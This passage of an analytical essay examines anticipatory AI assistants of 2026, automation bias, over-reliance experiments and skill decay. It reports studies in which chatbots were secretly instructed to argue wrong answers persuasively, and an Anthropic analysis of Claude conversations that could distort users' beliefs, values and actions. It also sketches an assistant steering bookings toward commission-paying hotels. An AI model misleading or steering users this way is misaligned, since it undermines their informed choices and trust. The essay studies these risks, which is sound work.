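The rule counts correct help as pure gain. Critics of anticipatory platforms believe that correct help has a cost too, because the person misses a chance to practise. One more term can represent their objection. The term is an illustration added here, and Horvitz's rule contains nothing like it. Let L be the value to her of the practice she loses when the help is right. Wanted help is then worth B − L, and the system should act when

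p > C/(B − L + C).

With B = 3 and C = 1 as before, the threshold rises quickly:

| Value of lost practice (L) | Act when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | Never |

At L = 3, the lost practice cancels the entire benefit, so the system can at best break even, and only if it is certain. Above 3, it does harm every time it acts. Better prediction doesn't fix this, because it makes the help correct more often, and she loses practice when the help is correct.

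For most hotel bookings by experienced travellers, L is probably close to zero, since one more booking would teach them little. It could be large for the teenage son who has never compared fares. L is difficult to estimate because any loss builds up over many occasions. Someone might lose her planning skill over a hundred bookings although no single booking causes a loss she would notice, so a system that assesses them one at a time would put L at about zero every time. Her reactions wouldn't help either, since she has no reason to reject a good booking to preserve an ability she hasn't missed yet. Experiments are needed to determine whether people really lose skill or learn less in this way.

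### What the reactions teach

After each suggestion, the platform adjusts its model, making similar suggestions more likely if she accepted it and less likely if she dismissed it. Both reactions are hard to interpret. She may dismiss a good suggestion because she is driving. She may keep a hotel booking because she likes the hotel or because cancelling means finding a password.

The platform also learns mainly about the things it offers. Suppose an assistant estimates p from the share of its recent offers that she accepted, and its threshold is 0.25. During a hectic week, she turns down everything. The estimate drops below the threshold, so the assistant stops making offers and collects no evidence that could raise the estimate again. An assistant that books first can make the opposite error. If it counts every booking she doesn't cancel as a success, its estimate rises and it books more.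 Engineers reduce these problems with exploration, which means occasionally offering something the model rates poorly to check whether the model is right. The user then has to put up with some suggestions she probably won't like.

Asking people what they want is slower but gives clearer answers. In September 2025 OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, a feature that researches topics for a user without being asked and delivers the results the next day. Users could steer the research by reporting what they found useful, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). A remark such as "fewer hotel deals, more about my father's town" is much closer than a click to a preference the user endorses, at least for users who bother to comment.

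### The assistants of late 2026

OpenAI said it built Pulse because a chatbot that waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". Fidji Simo, one of its executives, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that Pulse would help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". On this view, Pulse relieves people of the burden of noticing their own needs, which is also what worries critics.

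Three companies went much further in 2026. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI announced its Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. A dot is an agent that has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. It starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, and the user chooses what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. While nobody is using it, it looks through connected apps for ways to help, but only with tools that can read and not change anything, as the title of Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026) indicates.

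The makers' own descriptions of Muse and Dots compare as follows:

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Conversations, saved Instagram posts, apps the user connects | ChatGPT's memory, apps the user connects |
| What it does unasked | Makes suggestions, using details the user may have mentioned only once | Searches connected apps, sends notices and prepares work |
| What waits for approval | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase | Depends on the user's settings; purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet need approval |
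| What the user can switch off or undo | Access to any app, particular memories, use of her interactions to train Meta's models | The dot itself, which she can pause, and any task in progress |

In most of the published examples, the assistant notices a need and prepares a response, and the person approves it. A picture in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* shows the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that discovers that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she agrees. Reynar (2026) recounts in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that an early tester's dot noticed he had forgotten to invoice a publication, drafted the invoice, and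 sent it after he approved it. Most people would be glad of this help, but it leaves them only the last step, approving or rejecting a plan that somebody else's software has already worked out.

The makers have good reason to keep that step, because a mistake at this level can do serious harm. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told reporters that such systems, with little input from users, could damage someone's reputation, leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts" (Fast Company Middle East). Meta has added a second agent, called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission where necessary. OpenAI, in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), likewise describes a separate check before a dot acts, and rules that users can write.

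Users can give up some of this control. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler observes in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that many early adopters already let their agents finish certain tasks in the background. He expects others to follow as they come to trust the agents with particular jobs.

Some features that look anticipatory carry out requests the user made earlier. OpenAI's release notes for August 2026 announced that subscribers could set up tasks that start when a new email arrives or a colleague posts in Slack. The user decides in advance what the software should watch for and what it should do. A smaller feature, from October, drafts a request the user would otherwise have had to word. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the message box may fill with a guess at what the user will type next. The user can press Tab to accept the guess and edit it, but still has to send the message.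 These predictions are on by default for the Pro subscribers who can use them, though a setting turns them off (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

Google released a modest version earlier, Magic Cue, which arrived on its Pixel 10 phones in August 2025 and can bring up flight details when the owner calls an airline. Siegler finds it strange that Google didn't launch a full assistant before Meta, since the company already holds so many people's email and calendars and wouldn't have to persuade them to connect anything.

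Uptake is harder to judge than availability. Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, according to Siegler. OpenAI extended Dots from its more expensive plans to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December 2026, including in Europe, and companies with ChatGPT Enterprise now have them unless an administrator opts out. But neither an app's chart position, which reflects downloads, nor a default setting shows how many of a person's tasks the assistant starts. Siegler thinks most people still have no idea what to do with these products.

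### How often the guesses are right

Reviewers of the new assistants have been impressed. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, was sceptical of agents until her dot, with almost no setup, began sending observations that "honestly amazed" her. Siegler reports useful reminders every day, such as a prompt to answer a message before a deadline the sender had mentioned. These accounts may not be representative, since both reviewers write about technology for a living and people remember a good guess more readily than the notifications they dismissed. Controlled measurements are more mixed, and most are of older models.

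*Proactive Agent*, a 2025 conference paper by Yaxi Lu and colleagues, tested whether models could decide from records of people's computer activity when to offer help and what to offer. Another program, trained on human judgements, judged whether the person would have accepted. The best system, a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose, missed none of the occasions that called for help, but only about half of its offers were acceptable. That rate is well above the threshold of 0.25 in the first example and almost exactly at the threshold of 0.5 that applies when lost practice has a value of 2. The same rate could therefore justify frequent offers or almost none, depending on how much harm is done by a wrong offer and by a missed chance to practise.

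Agents scored lower on harder tasks. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), Gil Pasternak and colleagues gave agents a simulated worker's documents and messages, which contained a problem nobody had pointed out. The agent had to find the problem, identify its cause and choose the right way to resolve it. The best models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed all three steps 40% of the time. Both models are more than a year old, and the ones behind Muse and Dots would probably do considerably better.

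Nadine Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers who worked for five days with an assistant that made 229 unrequested suggestions about the quality of their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving finished work to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. The gap suggests that a system can correctly predict what a person needs but offer it at the wrong moment, which most measures of accuracy would count as a miss. Engagement is a generous measure of success because it includes reading a suggestion and deciding against it.

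OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory, described in *Dreaming*, check whether the model recalls facts about a user, respects her preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. OpenAI reports clear gains, but the tests cover answers to requests, so they can't show whether a user would have wanted an offer she didn't ask for.

None of the three studies of unrequested help asked people weeks later whether they were glad of it, or compared the system with a simple rule, such as predicting that this Friday will resemble the last one. That comparison matters because much of daily life repeats itself, so an assistant can look perceptive just by following such a rule.

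## Why people accept suggestions and stop checking them

Most of the 2026 assistants still ask the user to approve an offer, but this protects her only if she judges the offer before approving it. Researchers have long found that pilots, doctors and other users of automated aids often don't check the aids' advice, a tendency they call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes this research, describes two kinds of mistake this causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as an itinerary that allows only forty minutes to change planes. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For instance, she might not check her passport's expiry date because her assistant usually warns her about such things.

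People probably make more errors of omission with an anticipatory platform than with a chatbot, because the platform has taken over the task of detecting what needs attention. The evidence on this is thin, as few experiments test unrequested help.

### Effort, defaults and trust

Checking takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Busy people watch the things that often go wrong, so they pay less attention to a reliable aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when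 a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

Defaults also encourage people to accept an assistant's choices. Once an assistant has booked a hotel, the traveller can keep the booking by doing nothing, but to change it she has to find the booking, choose another hotel and perhaps lose a deposit. She may also take the booking as a recommendation, or start to think of the room as hers. The labelling experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it varied how much effort a correction took, not whether the system had acted first. To measure the effect of the default alone, a researcher could give some people a booked hotel and others the same hotel as a suggestion, and make refusing equally easy for both groups.

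Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people start out trusting, rather than building trust from a record of good answers, and lose trust only when they see errors. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the student's group, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth discussion, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

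Students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question 95% of the time if it had got all four earlier questions right, 80% if it had got two right, and 61% if it had got none right. They were so unsure of the fifth question that about 40% would have switched by chance. Their average confidence in their answer rose from 21% to 76% after the discussion, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

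The students could learn which chatbots to distrust because someone told them the answers. Across the experiments, people who got this feedback followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive to this group. Travellers get patchy feedback. Someone who misses a connection learns that the itinerary was bad, but may never learn that a better hotel nearby cost the same.

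Even students who knew that a chatbot was unreliable could not tell whether its false statements were honest errors or whether someone had instructed it to mislead them. They rated the two explanations almost equally likely. This matters when an assistant belongs to a company that earns commission, because a user might excuse a recommendation steered toward the company's profit as an honest error.

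### When checking isn't worth it

Someone who enjoys thinking and has no special trust in AI may still do best not to check. Let e be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, H the harm a check would prevent if it is, and K the cost of checking. Checking pays when

eH > K.

As an assistant improves, it makes fewer errors, but checking its suggestions takes about as much effort as before, so a sensible user checks less and lets the remaining errors through. Explanations can make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a traveller could check an itinerary in seconds if it listed the connection times, but she would need an evening to verify a paragraph on why a hotel is the best in Lisbon, and it might persuade her without being checked.

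Skipping checks can be right each time and still have a downside for her over a year. Suppose the woman's assistant makes fifty bookings a year, counting trains and restaurants. Checking a booking takes her ten minutes and catches any mistake. Mistakes occur in 4% of bookings and take her 100 minutes to sort out, so she loses an average of 0.04 × 100 = 4 minutes per unchecked booking. She is right to skip the check and save six minutes, which adds up to five hours over the year.

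Suppose that she has to check about ten bookings a year to stay able to recognise a bad one. If she skips all the others, checking any one booking won't preserve this ability, so she never has a reason to check the one in front of her. By December she has lost the ability. The next year the assistant's maker starts to favour hotels that pay commission, and the share of bad bookings rises to 20%. She now loses an average of 20 minutes on each unchecked booking. A ten-minute check would be worthwhile, but she can no longer tell which bookings are bad. Compared with someone who can, she loses ten minutes on each of the fifty bookings, or 500 minutes, which is more than she saved the year before. If she had checked ten bookings in the first year, she would have saved one hour less that year but kept the ability.

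The result depends on the invented numbers. If the assistant never gets worse, she is right to skip every check and saves hours. The example also assumes that the ability fades without use, a claim about deskilling that needs its own evidence.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of this kind of accumulation in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They argue that people hand over autonomy in steps too small to notice, and that with each step an adaptive system learns more about its user while she practises less. They think this answers the objection that people once worried about writing and calculators too, since those don't adapt to their users. The paper has no new data, and they call the existing evidence "convergent rather than conclusive". Adaptation would make the problem in the example worse, because her unchecked approvals would teach the assistant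 to produce bookings that look acceptable at a glance.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Letting a better judge decide is often wise. Someone who struggles with timetables and follows a planner that is right 95% of the time isn't over-relying on it, even when it is wrong. To tell reasonable reliance from over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone, whether the advice was right, and what the person could have known about its reliability. Jones and colleagues had all three pieces of information in their first experiment. The students who sided with a chatbot after watching it fail four times were over-relying on it, though this did them little harm because they were close to guessing on the last question anyway.

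The best-known recent experiments are by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person stays in charge of the reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which she adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

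In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

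Two further studies, with 485 and 450 people, tested whether circumstances change this:

| Condition | Followed wrong advice after opening the chat |
|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 75% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 80% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 58% |

Hurrying people made them less accurate but no more likely to follow a wrong answer. People rejected bad advice more than twice as often when they got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told at once whether they were right. Because they got the rewards and the feedback together, the study can't show which helped. Even with both, most people who asked for advice followed it when it was wrong. Across the studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely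 to.

The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves, and those working alone failed more than half of the puzzles, so many of those who followed it would probably have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. If that whole fall came from the puzzles on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points, which is still large.

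People who had the chatbot also scored higher on average, with about 51% correct against 46% for those without it, even though it was wrong half the time. On these figures, access to a chatbot would raise scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants weren't warned that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, and those who had found ordinary chatbots reliable had some reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They count every wrong answer that someone followed as surrender, which happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted a faulty chatbot. But this doesn't measure how carefully people checked the answer, and some may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

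People could also respond to doubtful advice by admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes them less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

### When people ignore good advice

Other experiments have found that people use AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Although the cadets followed bad advice less often, they were no better at accepting good advice. The study measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how many problems people would miss if the system didn't flag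 them.

Medical experts also rarely changed their judgements to agree with AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice, and the study recorded whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts crossed that threshold to agree with it only 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all the assessments. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

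The 7% rate in the pathology study and Shaw and Nave's 80% are closer than they look. Shaw and Nave counted only cases in which people had sought advice and the advice was wrong, whereas the pathology figure covers every assessment, including those where the AI agreed with the expert or was right. The pathology experts also knew the subject and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Because the study recorded those first answers, it shows more clearly than Shaw and Nave's what the advice changed in each case. By this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good, although an expert who moves towards an aid that is usually right may still be acting sensibly.

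Using a booking assistant is more like the puzzle experiments than the pathology one, because the traveller hasn't made a plan before the offer arrives and so has nothing to compare it with. But she also hasn't asked for help, which may make her more willing to reject the offer.

### What knowledge workers say

These experiments last minutes and mostly use tasks that matter little to the participants. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, in their jobs at least once a week. Each described three tasks from their work, which produced 936 usable examples. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI, in themselves and in their ability to evaluate its output. They also rated whether six mental activities, from recalling facts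 to judging quality, took more or less effort with the AI.

Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and mostly reported that the AI reduced the effort. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Many described moving from doing the work to overseeing it. For example, 125 checked output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 compared it with outside sources. Those who didn't think critically gave reasons such as lack of time or not knowing the subject well enough to improve the answer.

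The pattern fits the idea that skill makes checking easier, but doesn't prove it. People may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought, in which case their confidence is justified and their lack of checking does no harm.

Surveys like this can show when people believe they check and what they think stops them. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts. They first showed participants examples of critical thinking, which made the questions clearer but may have led some people to recognise it more readily in their own work. They didn't score the AI's output or plant errors in it, so the survey can't distinguish workers who sensibly accept a good draft from those who fail to notice a bad one. It also covers only tools that people chose to consult.

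### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Transcripts record what people did, not just what they remember. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues published the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

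One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might mislead her about what lives there. It might lead her to put economic needs above a forest that she cares about more. Or she might submit a public comment that the chatbot drafted, even though it doesn't express her position.

The definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to a person rather than her abilities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS isn't disempowered in this sense, and neither is someone who defers to good advice. The study therefore isn't evidence of deskilling, which counts as disempowering only when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

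A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly graded each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly handing over significant decisions counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. They also recorded conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being in a personal crisis or treating Claude as an authority.

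One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest, so the researchers did not have to read users' chats. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test with only four levels, since "moderate" counts as a match even when a person would have chosen "severe".

Severe cases were rare and mild ones fairly common, according to figures that Anthropic published with the study:

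| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

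The users were rarely passive. They asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. When they delegated actions, Claude most often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which people seem to have sent unchanged. These users still had to ask for the messages, but they wouldn't have to ask an assistant that drafted them unprompted.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, they seemed to have acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Several people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower limit because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

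Users liked many of the exchanges that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. When people had come to hold false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

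Ratings like these can influence how a chatbot behaves, because developers use them to train preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

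The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The data aren't enough to distinguish between several other possible explanations. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to report, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

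The study covers one company's chatbot, mostly running on a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and looks at conversations one at a time. It can measure how often people hand over personal decisions, but not how often they were wrong to. If a woman asks Claude to write every message to her father and sends each one unchanged, the transcript looks much the same whether Claude is expressing her meaning better than she could or gradually replacing it. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviewing users and following them across many conversations. That would at least let the woman say which had happened.

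## Whether people lose skills they hand over

People usually get worse at a skill they stop using, but those who delegate a task rarely stop being involved in it altogether. A traveller whose assistant books her hotels still reads the confirmations, and a pilot whose autopilot flies the route still watches the instruments. For someone who was already competent, keeping the skill depends on whether this remaining involvement provides enough practice.

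The assistants released in the autumn of 2026 are too new for anyone to know how years of use will affect people's skills. The best evidence comes from pilots, drivers and doctors, whose tools either run all the time or respond to a request, such as a destination typed into a phone. These tools don't learn their users' habits, so they aren't anticipatory platforms.

### How quickly unused skills fade

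*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In the typical experiment, researchers trained people to a set standard, tested them, then retested them after a period without practice. People had lost almost nothing straight after training, but after more than a year without practice they had lost about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average when training ended would by then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished it.

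Some kinds of skill held up better than others. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical ones. It was 1.00 when researchers measured accuracy and 0.32 when they measured speed. These averages combine different lengths of time without practice, which may explain part of each difference. They still suggest that a traveller would lose her ability to spot a bad connection sooner than her typing speed.

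But she would probably lose it more slowly than the people in these experiments. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, often with newly learned tasks such as mazes. Someone who has planned trips for twenty years has kept practising long after first getting it right. Psychologists call this overlearning, and earlier reviewers thought it protected a skill more than anything else. Losses also look smaller outside the laboratory. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

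The largest analysis is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), in which Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, 13 months when they measured speed, and 11 months when they measured a mix of the two. The dissertation behind this analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. That excludes reciting a recipe and would exclude choosing a flight, so the 6.5-month figure doesn't directly apply to planning a trip.

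Most of this research concerns people who stopped using a skill completely. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional use among the factors that may change how fast a skill fades, but someone who delegates a task will often watch a machine do it every day and hardly ever do it herself.

### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Airline pilots have handed work over to automation for decades. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at the mental work of flying, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. Today's pilots fly constantly but leave much of both kinds of work to automation.

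*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well 16 working Boeing 747 pilots had kept their manual flying skills by putting them in a simulator and taking away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next.

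The pilots flew by hand reasonably well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. On the way in to the airport, pilots without either aid strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on full autopilot, and left their course once in 48 opportunities.

Navigating without the computer went worse. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their careers, and none of them kept in practice. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next:

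| Error when navigating without the computer | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through without a navigation error.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Every pilot commented when the altimeter began to lag, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots trusted them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

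The study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because nobody had tested them before they began to use the automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew without it. The sample was small, most of the pilots had never flown to the airport, and the researchers had told the copilot not to offer the help a real one would. Beacon navigation may also be harder than holding a course. But the results match the 1971 experiment, which did have earlier scores.

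About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who follow the computer's work keep their skills, while those who don't follow it lose them. If so, people who delegate can practice a skill by supervising attentively. However, a pilot who is distracted in the simulator could make mistakes that day without having lost any skill.

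### Satellite navigation

Far more people have handed over navigation on the ground. The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley’s Mythology of Human Amplification*, an essay by the neuroscientist Tim Requarth, describes a study in which people navigated a virtual London inside a brain scanner. When they worked out the route themselves, activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, rose with the complexity of each junction. When they followed directions, the hippocampus showed little activity. So people's brains do less navigating while a machine navigates for them, but that doesn't establish that they navigate worse afterwards.

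*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual routes without any aid. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. Of the 13 drivers retested three years later, those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. Requarth writes in The Third Hemisphere that GPS caused the declines, but 13 people are too few to establish that, especially since the drivers chose how much to use GPS. A driver whose spatial memory was failing for some other reason might use it more often. The heavy users hadn't thought they had a poor sense of direction, which counts against this explanation, though people can be wrong about that.

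Requarth also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 23 studies, which links GPS use to a poorer sense of direction and less knowledge of the surroundings. Causation could run the other way in both cases, since people who get lost easily have good reason to use GPS. Knowledge of the surroundings also isn't quite a skill. Someone who follows her phone around Lisbon for a weekend may learn very little about the city and still read a map as well as before.

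Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs studied Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, who began to use GPS in the mid-1990s. Before that, as Requarth recounts, the hunters found their way by wind-shaped snowdrifts, tides and thousands of place names, which took years to learn. During a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard, an elder realised that the GPS was leading the party towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, so he took over and guided them by the wind and the drifts.

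The elder had lost no skill, but Aporta and Higgs worried about everyone else, because a hunter could now travel successfully "knowing nothing about navigation". A community can lose a skill because younger people don't learn it, even if the adults who have it get no worse. This is closer to what Charles Ess calls no-skilling than to deskilling, and it had begun before GPS arrived. Snowmobiles had already replaced the slow dog-sled journeys on which older hunters taught younger ones to read the land.

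### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

In a survey of US health workers reported by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills to AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only one study that directly supports this worry.

That study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera inside the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and automatically marks anything that looks like a polyp. It responds only to the image, not to anything it has learned about the doctor. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the adenoma detection rate, to judge doctors' skill.

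*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

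A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. Six of them had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial began. (The other seven had less experience, and they showed no significant loss either.) The results for experienced doctors in the two countries compare as follows:

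| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Timing of the later examinations | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After they had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
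| Detection rate | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

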